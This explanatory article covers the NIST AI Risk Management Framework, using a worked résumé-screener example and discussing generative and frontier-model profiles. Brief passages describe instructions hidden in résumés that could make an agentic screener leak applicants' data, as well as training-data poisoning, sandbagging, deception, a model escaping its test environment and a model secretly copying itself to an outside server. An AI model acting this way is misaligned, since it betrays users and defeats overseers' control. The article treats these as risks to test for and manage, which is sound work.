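# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its approach to trustworthy AI

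## What the framework is and what it means by risk and trustworthiness

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (NIST, 2023) has about forty pages in two parts. The first part explains how to think about risk and names seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The second organises the practical work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST is revising the framework, and by November 2026 it was writing "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (NIST, 2026).

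NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and works on measurement and technical standards. It is not a regulator, so it cannot license an AI system or fine the company behind one. Like NIST's earlier frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy, the AI RMF lists outcomes, and each organisation chooses the ones that suit it. Only a separate source, such as a statute or a contract, can require an organisation to use the AI RMF.

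### The mandate and the drafting

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, a division of the defence authorisation law for 2021 (Public Law 116-283). Congress passed that law over a presidential veto on 1 January 2021, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*. The provision, now in title 15 of the U.S. Code (*§ 278h–1*), gives NIST's director two years to work with public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" and requires periodic updates.

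The statute sets six conditions. The framework must offer standards and practices for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks. It must set common definitions, include case studies, align with international standards where appropriate and draw on voluntary consensus standards. It may not require anyone to use a particular technology product. The requirement for common definitions most clearly shaped the framework. Congress named twelve aspects of trustworthiness to define, and most of them reappear among the framework's seven characteristics. "Ethics" was on the list but did not become a characteristic of its own. The characteristics also include accountability, reliability and resilience, which Congress did not list.

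Drafting took eighteen months and began with a request for information on 29 July 2021, in which NIST (2021) already described the planned document as voluntary guidance. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) gives most of the later dates: a first workshop in October 2021, a concept paper on 13 December, a first draft and second workshop in March 2022, a second draft in August, and a third workshop in October to discuss it. On the day of release, NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts, from more than 240 organisations.

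NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) proposed "implementation tiers", a scale for judging whether an organisation's processes and resources were sufficient. Version 1.0 has no tiers, so there is no official grade that companies can claim or buyers can demand. The concept paper also urged emphasis on low-probability, high-consequence effects and on the alignment of increasingly powerful AI systems, in a passage that the final version omits. The final version mentions low-probability, high-impact risks only in passing, and catastrophic risks in an instruction about when to stop development.

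### Risk as likelihood and consequence

The framework defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be good or bad. NIST adapted this definition from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, which also includes both kinds of consequence. Harm may fall on individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment, so a company that counts only its own losses does not fully measure its risk.

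NIST does not specify how to combine an event's probability with the magnitude of its consequences. The usual shortcut is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 100,000 refund questions a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, at a cost of $50 per mistake. The expected harm is 1,000 × $50, or $50,000 a year. Suppose another system controls valves in a chemical plant, with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $50 million of damage. Its expected harm is also $50,000 a year.

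The two cases still need different handling. The shop can estimate its error rate from a few weeks of complaints, pay the refunds and fix the bot. The plant's operators can learn very little from experience. If their estimate is right, the chance of ten years without an accident is about 99 per cent; if the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still about 90 per cent, so a decade without an accident is little evidence that the estimate is right. The accident might also kill people, and NIST calls for the most urgent priority and the most thorough process for risks of serious injury or death, whatever the product of likelihood and magnitude of harm.

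NIST suggests a higher initial priority for AI systems that are trained on personal data or whose outputs affect people, and a lower one for systems that interact only with other computers and learn from data such as measurements of the physical environment. It adds that systems in the second group can still have safety consequences downstream. That caveat matters more than the general rule for the valve controller, which a reader could otherwise assign a low priority.

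### Sociotechnical systems, the lifecycle and AI actors

NIST defines an AI system as a machine-based system that generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. It calls these systems "socio-technical", meaning that their risks depend on people and institutions as well as on code. For example, two employers might buy the same tool for ranking job applicants. If a recruiter at one reads every application and treats the score as a second opinion, while software at the other rejects everyone below a cutoff, the same model errors will affect applicants quite differently. Human review is not automatically a safeguard, however. NIST warns that people often assume AI systems are more objective than humans, and that in some perceptual tasks humans and AI together produce more biased decisions than either alone.

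To track where risk enters, NIST borrowed a lifecycle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 2022 classification of AI systems has five dimensions. Work on a system starts in its application context, where people decide what it is for, and moves through data and input, the AI model, and task and output. It then returns to the application context, where people operate and monitor the deployed system. The fifth dimension, people and planet, sits at the centre of the lifecycle diagram and represents human rights and general well-being.

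NIST's main change was to give more prominence to test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which it wants done at every stage. This includes checking the assumptions behind the data during design, and tracking incidents and recalibrating the model during operation. NIST also recommends, as best practice, that the people who verify and validate a model not be the people who built it.

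The organisations and individuals who do all this are AI actors. NIST uses the OECD's definition, "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". Its appendix lists designers, developers, deployers, operators, evaluators, procurement officers and boards of directors, who all fit that definition. NIST stretches the definition by also including affected communities and the general public, who may never interact with the system. These two groups provide context and help define the limits of acceptable use, while the others manage the risks.

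A developer and a deployer can see different risks in the same model because each lacks information the other has. Suppose a company releases a general language model and a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes. The developer knows the training data and test results but may not know that hospitals are among its customers. The hospital knows its patients and what a missed allergy would do to them, but it cannot inspect the training data, and the developer may not disclose how it measured risk. Even if both measure risk, their metrics may not match. NIST says that all the actors involved share responsibility for making the system fit for purpose. This principle is hard to dispute, but it does not establish which tests the hospital can leave to the developer. The two have to settle that between themselves, ideally in the contract.

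### Why AI risk is hard to measure

NIST acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different uses. Existing metrics can oversimplify or miss differences between affected groups, and people can game them. Some reflect the institution that devised them more than the harm they are meant to measure.

Risk measured early in an AI system's lifecycle may differ from risk measured later, because some risks stay latent until the system or its surroundings change. Laboratory results may also not carry over to real use. The hospital's summariser, for example, could do well on tidy test notes but fail on abbreviations that only one ward uses.

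The systems themselves create other difficulties. Some are opaque, either because nobody can explain how they work or because the developer documented too little. Third-party data, software and hardware bring in risks that the buyer did not create and may be unable to see. New risks emerge after deployment, so monitoring has to continue. Where a system replaces human work, a fair assessment needs a human baseline, which is hard to establish because machines do the work differently and make different errors.

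Many of these problems are worse for AI than for ordinary software. In comparing the two, NIST cites training data that goes stale, hard-to-predict failures in large pre-trained models, and immature testing standards. NIST also says that failure to measure a risk doesn't show that the risk is either high or low, so assessors should treat an empty cell in a risk register as "unknown".

### The seven characteristics

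NIST uses "trustworthiness" to mean the goal an organisation should pursue when it manages these risks. It divides trustworthiness into seven characteristics, several of which combine two qualities, and takes a number of the definitions from international standards.

A *valid and reliable* system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, as shown by objective evidence, and performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. NIST treats this as the base for the other characteristics, since a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other respect. It includes accuracy, which is closeness to the true values, and robustness, which is the ability to maintain performance when circumstances change, and the two can conflict. Because validity is specific to a use, evidence from one use does not automatically apply to another.

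A *safe* system does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Whether a system counts as safe therefore depends heavily on those conditions, and an assessor should ask who defined them. NIST's practical suggestions include realistic simulation, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down when it strays from its intended behaviour.

A *secure and resilient* system protects its confidentiality, integrity and availability against unauthorised access, and withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully when it has to. The threats NIST considers include poisoned training data, inputs crafted to fool the model, and theft of the model.

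*Accountable and transparent* is the characteristic that relates to all the others, and NIST's diagram shows it as a vertical box beside them. Transparency is the extent to which people who interact with a system can get information about it and its outputs, whether or not they know they are dealing with AI. Accountability requires transparency, although NIST never quite defines accountability. A transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair, but it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system has these faults.

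An *explainable and interpretable* system lets people understand how it works and what its output means. NIST distinguishes transparency, which covers what happened, from explainability, which covers how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which covers why it did so and what that means for the user. If a system refuses a loan, transparency would mean having a record of the refusal, explainability an account of how the model weighed the application, and interpretability a reason that the applicant can understand and perhaps act on.

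A *privacy-enhanced* system follows the norms and practices that protect human autonomy, identity and dignity, including people's control over information about themselves. AI creates an additional privacy risk because a model can infer private facts that nobody disclosed to it.

The seventh characteristic is *fair, with harmful bias managed*. NIST offers no single test of fairness because, it says, standards differ between cultures and applications. It sorts bias into three kinds: systemic bias in institutions and society, computational and statistical bias in data and algorithms, and human-cognitive bias in how people read and use the output. All three can occur without any intent to discriminate. Removing a harmful bias does not guarantee fairness, since a system may make balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be unusable for people with certain disabilities.

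### Tradeoffs between the characteristics

An organisation can rarely maximise all seven characteristics at once. NIST's examples include trade-offs between interpretability and privacy, between predictive accuracy and interpretability, and, when data are sparse, between privacy and accuracy. For example, one common way to protect individuals' privacy is to add random noise to statistics about them. Noise of about 5 hardly changes a count of 20,000 patients, but it changes a count of 20 by a quarter. The loss of accuracy therefore falls mostly on small groups, so a decision about privacy also affects fairness.

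Analysis can show that two characteristics of trustworthiness conflict and by how much, but NIST says such analyses "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values at stake in the context, and the organisation should reach it in a way that is transparent and that it can justify. NIST also leaves the choice of metrics and their thresholds to human judgement. Someone checking whether a company has applied the framework should therefore expect a record of the options it compared, who chose between them and why, rather than just a statement that it "balanced" the characteristics.

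NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which seems to rule out giving up any of them. But it also accepts that all seven rarely apply in every setting and that some matter more than others. The two positions are consistent if "weakest" refers only to the characteristics that matter for the use in question. That reading is sensible, but it makes the first decision, about which characteristics matter, the easiest one to make for convenience.

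### Risk tolerance

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's or AI actor's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives, but it does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. It says organisations should follow any limits that the law, their sector or their profession already sets. Where there are none, they should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves and then use the framework to manage risk accordingly. NIST concedes that where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply.

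The framework leaves each organisation to set its own limits on risk. Suppose two hospitals test the same screening tool and find that it misses 4 per cent of tumours. The first hospital accepts up to 5 per cent and buys the tool, while the second accepts only 2 per cent and declines. Both may have followed the framework faithfully. Readers can therefore learn little about how safe an organisation's systems are from its use of the AI RMF unless they also know what limits it chose and how it chose them.

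Another difficulty with the definition is that it refers to an organisation's readiness to *bear* risk, yet NIST also observes that residual risk, the part that remains after risk treatment, directly affects end users and communities. In the first hospital, the patients with missed tumours bear it. NIST wants providers to document residual risk so that users know about it, and it encourages organisations to gather outside views, but the hospital still decides whether to accept 5 per cent.

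## Applying the four functions to an AI system

Once an organisation has decided how much risk to bear, it has to apply that decision in its daily work. The second part of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* covers this in four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory states an outcome, such as having a way to keep an inventory of the organisation's AI systems. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern, go on to Map and then move to Measure or Manage, returning to earlier functions as they learn more, but it says the list is not a checklist and does not have to be followed in order.

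The employer and all the figures in this example are invented. The employer wants to buy résumé-screening software that scores each application and shortlists the best for recruiters to read. Before using it on new candidates, the employer tests it on 1,000 old applications, 600 from men and 400 from women.

### Govern

Govern deals with the organisation rather than with any one system. The inventory (Govern 1.6) matters because head office cannot manage a screener that it doesn't know a regional manager has bought. Under Govern 1.1, the employer's lawyers list the laws that apply. The Playbook, NIST's online companion to the framework, mentions employment activities that affect people with disabilities as a source of legal risk. Govern 2.1 covers clear roles, and Govern 2.3 covers executives' responsibility for decisions about risk. The employer makes its head of recruitment the owner of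 the screener and gives her the authority to switch it off.

Because the screener comes from a vendor, Govern 6 also applies. It covers policies for third-party risk and contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems. NIST warns that a supplier's risk tolerance may not match its customer's, so the employer negotiates a contract that lets it test the software, see which features of a résumé affect the score and get advance notice of updates. It also keeps enough recruiters to read applications by hand if the software fails. NIST does not prescribe these contract terms, and a much weaker contract, in which the vendor merely promised that its product was fair, could also be accepted as a policy on third-party risk.

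NIST may revise or remove Govern 3, which covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). An employer that cites subcategory numbers in its policies should record which version of the framework it used.

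### Map

In Map, the employer describes what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. Map 1.1 covers purposes, laws, settings, users and assumptions. The employer writes that the screener will help recruiters decide which warehouse-supervisor applications to read. Under Map 3.3, the employer specifies that scope so later readers can see that nobody approved the software for hiring engineers or deciding promotions.

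Under Map 5.1, the employer estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outside the team. The vendor's documents show that gaps in employment lower an applicant's score. Recruiters point out that more of their female applicants than male applicants have taken time off to care for children. The employer records that qualified women are likely to lose the chance of an interview, and sets a tolerance for this harm under Map 1.5. The proportion of female applicants who reach the shortlist must be at least 0.80 times the proportion of male applicants who do. NIST does not prescribe this threshold or the use of a ratio as the test.

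NIST also suggests discussing alternatives that do not use AI. Recruiters could read all 1,000 applications in 50 hours at three minutes each, so the employer has to explain why the software is worth its risks. By the end of Map, NIST expects an organisation to know enough to make an initial decision on whether to proceed. This employer approves the software for testing but not yet for use.

### Measure

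NIST wants organisations to measure the most significant risks first and to document any risks they will not or cannot measure (Measure 1.1). Independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers, should take part (Measure 1.3), and test conditions should resemble those of real use (Measure 2.3). Measure 2 also covers the trustworthiness characteristics. The employer might choose the tests below, but NIST prescribes none of them.

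| Characteristic | Subcategory | Possible test of the screener |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 2.5 | Recruiters judge shortlisted applications without seeing the scores |
| Safe | 2.6 | Staff check that unreadable files go to a person instead of a rejection pile |
| Secure and resilient | 2.7 | Testers hide keywords and instructions in résumés |
| Accountable and transparent | 2.8 | Staff try to trace who approved a given rejection |
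| Explainable and interpretable | 2.9 | Recruiters explain a score, and the vendor checks whether they are right |
| Privacy-enhanced | 2.10 | Testers check whether scores reveal illness or pregnancy |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | 2.11 | Analysts compare shortlisting rates between groups |

The screener does badly on the fairness test. It shortlists 180 of the 600 men (30 per cent) and 84 of the 400 women (21 per cent), so the women's rate is 0.70 times the men's. Recruiters judge 198 of the 264 people on the shortlist (75 per cent) to be qualified.

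NIST asks for measures of uncertainty alongside such results. The best estimate of the ratio is 0.70, but with samples of this size the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.88, so the true figure could be above the floor. Unless recruiters read a sample of the 736 applications that the software rejected, the employer also cannot tell how many qualified people it missed, or whether it missed qualified women more often than qualified men.

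### A Playbook entry

For each subcategory the Playbook gives a short explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in the documentation, and references. The framework's own text for Measure 2.11 asks only for an evaluation of fairness and bias and a record of the results. The Playbook's page on this function, NIST's *Measure*, adds about two dozen suggestions, of which the employer might use these:

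| Suggested action | What the employer records |
|---|---|
| Identify the type of harm | Allocational: women lose access to interviews |
| Identify the groups at risk, including overlapping ones | Women; women over 40; applicants with disabilities |
| Quantify the harm with general and context-specific metrics | Ratio of shortlisting rates; shortlisting rate after a career break |
| Look for features that act as proxies for group membership | Length of employment gaps |
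| Define an acceptable difference | A ratio of at least 0.80 |
| Define what happens if the difference is larger | No release until a changed version passes a new test |

Whether a screener passes a fairness test can depend on the metric used. NIST's examples include demographic parity, which compares selection rates as the employer's ratio does, and equalized odds, which compares error rates. The Playbook does not specify which metric the employer should use.

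NIST's online resource centre hosts the Playbook and a web version of the *AI Risk Management Framework* with its appendices. NIST will update the Playbook only after it finishes revising the framework, so the two may not match for a time.

### Where the bias comes from

A ratio of 0.70 could have several causes. NIST's Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives more detail on the framework's three kinds of bias, and the employer would look for each in a different place.

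Systemic bias could come from past hiring practices reflected in the data. If past employers passed over people who had taken leave, a model trained on records of those careers will reproduce that preference even if every record is accurate. Statistical bias could arise if the training data include too few women, which would make the scores less accurate for them. Human bias enters when recruiters treat a low score as conclusive. It may also affect the 75 per cent figure, which depends on the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified.

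Removing the employment-gap feature would deal with one proxy. Other features, such as the date of the last promotion, might carry much the same information, and the recruiters would be no less biased. The employer would have to follow candidates through to job offers to find out whether a fairer shortlist leads to fairer hiring.

### Attacks on the screener

Applicants have a motive to manipulate a screener. To support security testing, NIST publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The taxonomy, the AI 100-2 series, classifies attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its 2025 edition covers both predictive systems, such as the screener, and generative ones.

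An applicant who hides keywords in white text to get a higher score is attacking the finished system. The applicant controls one document and probably knows little about the model. A vendor's employee who plants false examples in the training data attacks before the system is finished, knows far more about the model and can affect every later applicant. Checks on incoming files might catch the applicant but not the employee, so a single security test is not enough.

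On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft successor, Special Publication 2400-102, for comment until 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same basic classification and concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions through other software. NIST has added a separate index of such attacks. They would matter to the employer if it later let the screener email candidates or edit personnel records. Hidden instructions in a résumé could then make the screener leak other applicants' details as well as raise a score.

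### ARIA: testing with people

NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) examines how applications behave when people use them. It has three kinds of test. Model testing uses fixed prompts to check whether an application does what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it normally and then fill in a questionnaire.

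Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (2025) that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs, and plan a trip. Each everyday task represented something more serious. Spoilers, for example, stood in for private or dangerous information. An application broke its rules if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content.

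Seven annotators reviewed 508 dialogues. Even with such simple tasks, they often could not tell whether an application had broken a rule. In the initial, uncalibrated annotations that NIST (2025) published, they answered this question 741 times and chose "unable to determine" 111 times.

NIST combined the annotators' labels and the testers' answers into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains that NIST used means and medians of the individual answers to score model testing, red teaming and field testing separately, then took the highest of the three as the overall score. One trip planner scored 2.88, a television application 4.29 and a meal planner 6.30. The meal planner's overall score came entirely from model testing, for which NIST lists just eight prompts. It scored 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field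 testing, so a simple average of the three would have been about 4.2. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, or that the scripted prompts did not reflect how people plan meals.

The three overall scores are based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. They have no measure of uncertainty, so Greenberg and colleagues rule out using them to rank models. The scores also cover only validity and reliability. Nineteen testers is a small start for field testing, which NIST designed to draw on a large number of human interactions.

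ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so the employer could not use it to get its screener certified. In March 2026 NIST (2026) still listed ARIA among its current work, but the documents on the programme's website, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, relate to the pilot and show no later round. NIST also never published the results of a separate two-day ARIA exercise with about 40 researchers, reportedly because of political pressure, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

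A newer draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), may suit the employer better. NIST opened it for comment in August 2026, with a deadline of 6 October. It gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations and covers statistical models as well as language models and agents, according to the American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

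### Manage

Under Manage 1.1, the employer decides whether the screener achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. At 0.70, the screener fails the employer's own test. Manage 1.3 lists mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting as responses to a high-priority risk. Making the vendor pay for legal claims would transfer some of the financial risk but not help the women the software rejects. The employer chooses mitigation, has the vendor switch off the employment-gap feature and repeats the test.

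| | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted | 180 of 600 (30%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| Women shortlisted | 84 of 400 (21%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |
| Ratio of the two rates | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Shortlisted people judged qualified | 198 of 264 (75%) | 203 of 280 (72.5%) |

The screener now passes, but the shortlist has 16 more people on it, of whom a net 5 are qualified and 11 are not. The employer never set a minimum for the proportion of qualified people, so it has to decide whether 72.5 per cent is good enough after seeing the result. The pass is also uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.03. A careful employer would test more applications before release, though an employer in a hurry could release the screener now and truthfully say that it had met its tolerance.

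If the employer does go ahead, it documents the residual risk (Manage 1.4). Women still reach the shortlist less often than men, and at the men's rate 120 women would be on it instead of 100. Manage 2.4 covers ways to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and who is responsible for doing so. Manage 4.1 adds a monitoring plan that includes appeals, incident response and decommissioning. NIST does not set the intervals or triggers, so the employer decides to recalculate the ratio every month, suspend the screener after two consecutive months below 0.80, and have a recruiter reread the application of anyone who appeals. It also checks each vendor update (Manage 3.1), since an update could restore the employment-gap feature.

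The employer can write a Current Profile of how it manages the screener's risks and a Target Profile of the outcomes it wants, then use the gaps between them to plan further work. NIST mentions hiring as a possible subject for a profile but doesn't prescribe a template.

### How application goes wrong

An employer can do much of this through paperwork alone. About half of the 72 subcategories call for documentation, and Measure 2.11, on fairness, asks only that results be evaluated and documented. Measure 2.6, on safety, is stricter because it says residual risk must not exceed the organisation's tolerance. An employer that recorded a ratio of 0.70, marked it as accepted and released the screener would arguably satisfy the fairness subcategory. Some organisations may have no number, only a policy that says they test for bias. An assessor should ask for the test data, the calculation and an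 example of a decision that changed because of a result.

Metrics are also easy to game, as NIST warns in the Playbook's entry for Measure 2.13. The employer could have reached 0.80 by shortlisting the same 84 women and only 157 men, which would not have helped any women. It could also have added women whom recruiters were bound to reject at the next stage. Tracking the number of qualified women who reach an interview alongside the ratio would expose both tricks.

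The third failure is setting the tolerance after seeing the results. An employer that measures 0.70 and then adopts a floor of 0.65 has not tested anything. NIST places tolerance-setting in Map but lets users take the functions in almost any order. Its Playbook also suggests recalibrating tolerances in light of monitoring, which can be legitimate but can also be an excuse to fit the tolerance to the results. The employer should therefore date each tolerance and, when changing one, record the old value, the reason for the change and who approved it.

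### Evidence that the framework reduces harm

NIST released version 1.0 without evidence that using it reduces harm. It left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work and encouraged organisations to check periodically whether the framework had improved their own risk management. Most of the benefits NIST expected are better processes, such as explicit go/no-go decisions and greater capacity for testing, and a company could gain all of these while still harming as many people as before.

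The ARIA pilot does not provide the missing evidence, because it tested applications and did not compare organisations that use the framework with those that don't. A useful study might compare wrongful rejections at employers that adopted the framework with those at similar employers that did not, though isolating the framework's effect would still be hard. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) describes the framework as an organisational one that does not infer risk from a system's observed behaviour. The screener improved because the employer removed one feature, which it might have done without any framework.

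## Applying the framework to generative and frontier models

The résumé screener had one purpose, and almost every later step depended on it. Because the employer knew what the software was for, it knew which applicants the software might harm and which ratio to test. The developer of a general-purpose language model has no single purpose to start from and cannot foresee every use, since people may use the same model to tutor children, write code and plan chemistry experiments.

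NIST ranks risks within "a given context of use", and for many risks the deployer can supply the context that the developer lacks. But some dangers come with the model itself. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, a hospital that uses it to summarise notes cannot remove that ability. Other dangers arise before deployment. Thieves could steal a model during development, or a model that acts through software could break out of its test environment.

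Developers of generative and frontier models also have to consider uses they do not intend. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. It adds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

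### The Generative AI Profile

NIST applies the framework to generative AI mainly through a profile, a version of the framework adapted to one technology. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), numbered NIST AI 600-1, describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST (2025) says it wrote the profile, released in July 2024, partly to fulfil an executive order of 30 October 2023.

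| Risk | Example of the concern |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for making weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements that the model presents confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats or encouragement of self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data from training material |
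| Environmental impacts | Energy use in training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse results for some groups; outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Mass production of false or misleading content |
| Information security | Help for hackers; attacks on the model itself |
| Intellectual property | Reproduction of copyrighted work |
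| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Fake intimate images of real people |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party parts that nobody has checked properly |

The profile has more than 200 suggested actions. NIST lists each one under a subcategory of the framework and labels it with the risks it addresses, so a developer can find the actions for a single risk.

NIST worries that a model could help people without scientific training find and understand information about CBRN weapons, much of which is already public. Studies available in 2024 had found that language models gave little more help than a search engine in planning a biological attack, and NIST noted that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and facilities. It thought specialised design tools for biology and chemistry might help more than language models. The developer of a 2026 model can't rely on those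 studies, because they tested much weaker models.

Under Govern 1.3, NIST suggests that before a highly capable model exists, its developer write a plan for testing CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities, with a policy for responding to the results. The developer should also set minimum thresholds for go/no-go decisions and plan how to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. Under Map 4.1, the developer's data policies should account for CBRN information in the training data. Under Measure 2.6, testers check how the system handles requests for help with weapons.

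NIST does not set the thresholds. Suppose a model refuses 194 of 200 dangerous questions in testing and answers the other six. Whether six is too many depends on what the answers contain. Five might repeat what is in an encyclopaedia, while the sixth gives would-be attackers a step they had been missing. A developer could follow every CBRN action in the profile and still release this model.

### Berkeley's profile for model developers

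The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, publishes a profile for a narrower audience. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* mainly for developers of the largest and most advanced models, but they expect evaluators, regulators and companies that build on those models to use it too. Version 1.1, from January 2025, incorporates actions from NIST's profile.

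Barrett and colleagues treat 11 of the framework's 72 subcategories as the minimum.

| Subcategory | What the model developer does |
|---|---|
| Govern 2.1 | Takes on the tasks for which it has the best information or ability |
| Govern 4.2 | Reports risk factors to customers, regulators and others |
| Map 1.1 | Identifies foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses |
| Map 1.5 | Sets thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks |
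| Map 5.1 | Asks whether the model could have severe or catastrophic impacts |
| Measure 1.1 | Uses red teams to look for dangerous capabilities |
| Measure 3.2 | Tracks important risks that it cannot yet measure |
| Manage 1.1 | Reviews all these steps before go/no-go decisions |
| Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Reduces risk, for example through outside audits, gradual scale-up and staged release |

The entry for Govern 2.1 helps a hospital decide which tests it can leave to the developer of its model, a question NIST left open. Under Berkeley's rule, the developer tests for dangerous capabilities because it can examine the model far more closely, and the hospital tests the model's summaries on its own wards.

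The Berkeley profile changes Map 1.5 the most. NIST's wording only requires an organisation's risk tolerances to be "determined and documented", however high they are. Barrett and colleagues want thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks, and they want developers to check them before major stages of development as well as before release. For instance, a developer might decide not to scale up any model that gives untrained people substantial help with a biological weapon. It would specify the test in advance and run it before each large training run. If a model failed, the developer would not start the next run, whereas NIST's wording alone would let it document a higher tolerance and continue.

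Version 1.1 also adds material on deception and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms during tests. It leaves AI agents for a future version.

### A framework designed for narrow systems

Ziosi and colleagues argue that most AI risk standards were designed for narrow systems, which perform a limited range of tasks. They sort the resulting problems into three types: a lack of scientific consensus, conflict with established risk management, and failure to do what experts already agree on. New wording in NIST's revised framework could resolve a conflict between methods, but it couldn't give a developer the probability of a model-assisted attack when scientists don't know it.

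One such conflict is over transferring and accepting risk, both of which Manage 1.3 allows. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both from their definition of mitigation because neither reduces harm. For example, insurance against a pandemic would protect a model developer's finances but not anyone's health.

Profiles make the framework flexible, which is the best defence against the complaint that it can't cover general-purpose models. NIST published the generative profile 18 months after version 1.0 without changing the core, and Berkeley built a stricter profile on the same subcategories. But developers don't have to use the stricter profile, and they can say they follow the AI RMF without having read either one.

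### Thresholds and the instruction to stop

Critics also object that NIST never says how much risk is too much. Defenders can cite one sentence in version 1.0, where NIST writes that if a system presents unacceptable risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. NIST's examples are cases where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

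This is stronger than most of the framework, and it covers development as well as release. But the sentence is in the opening discussion of priorities, not among the 72 subcategories, so an assessor who works through only the subcategories could miss it. NIST also doesn't define "catastrophic", and published definitions differ. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the term for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) groups catastrophic with existential risks and emphasizes consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse. It lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among the main sources. If a model secretly copied itself to an outside server and did no further damage, a developer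 using the second definition would have good reason to stop, but one using the first could argue that harm on that scale wasn't expected.

"Present" is just as troublesome. If an attack would kill 5 million people, a model that raises its probability by one in a million adds 5 expected deaths, while one that raises it by one in a hundred adds 50,000. Both models pose a risk of catastrophe. If any probability counts, nobody could develop a highly capable model, but if the catastrophe has to be likely, even the one-in-a-hundred model could go ahead. NIST doesn't set a threshold between these extremes or say who decides when the risk is "sufficiently" managed.

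As written, the sentence can't stop a developer that wants to continue. But a developer that claims to follow the framework should be able to say what would make it stop. A workable answer would name the outcome to prevent, the test result that triggers a halt, the person with authority to order it and the conditions for starting again. The World Internet Conference recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. With such thresholds, the developer doesn't have to estimate the probability of an attack, but somebody still has to judge which capabilities are too dangerous.

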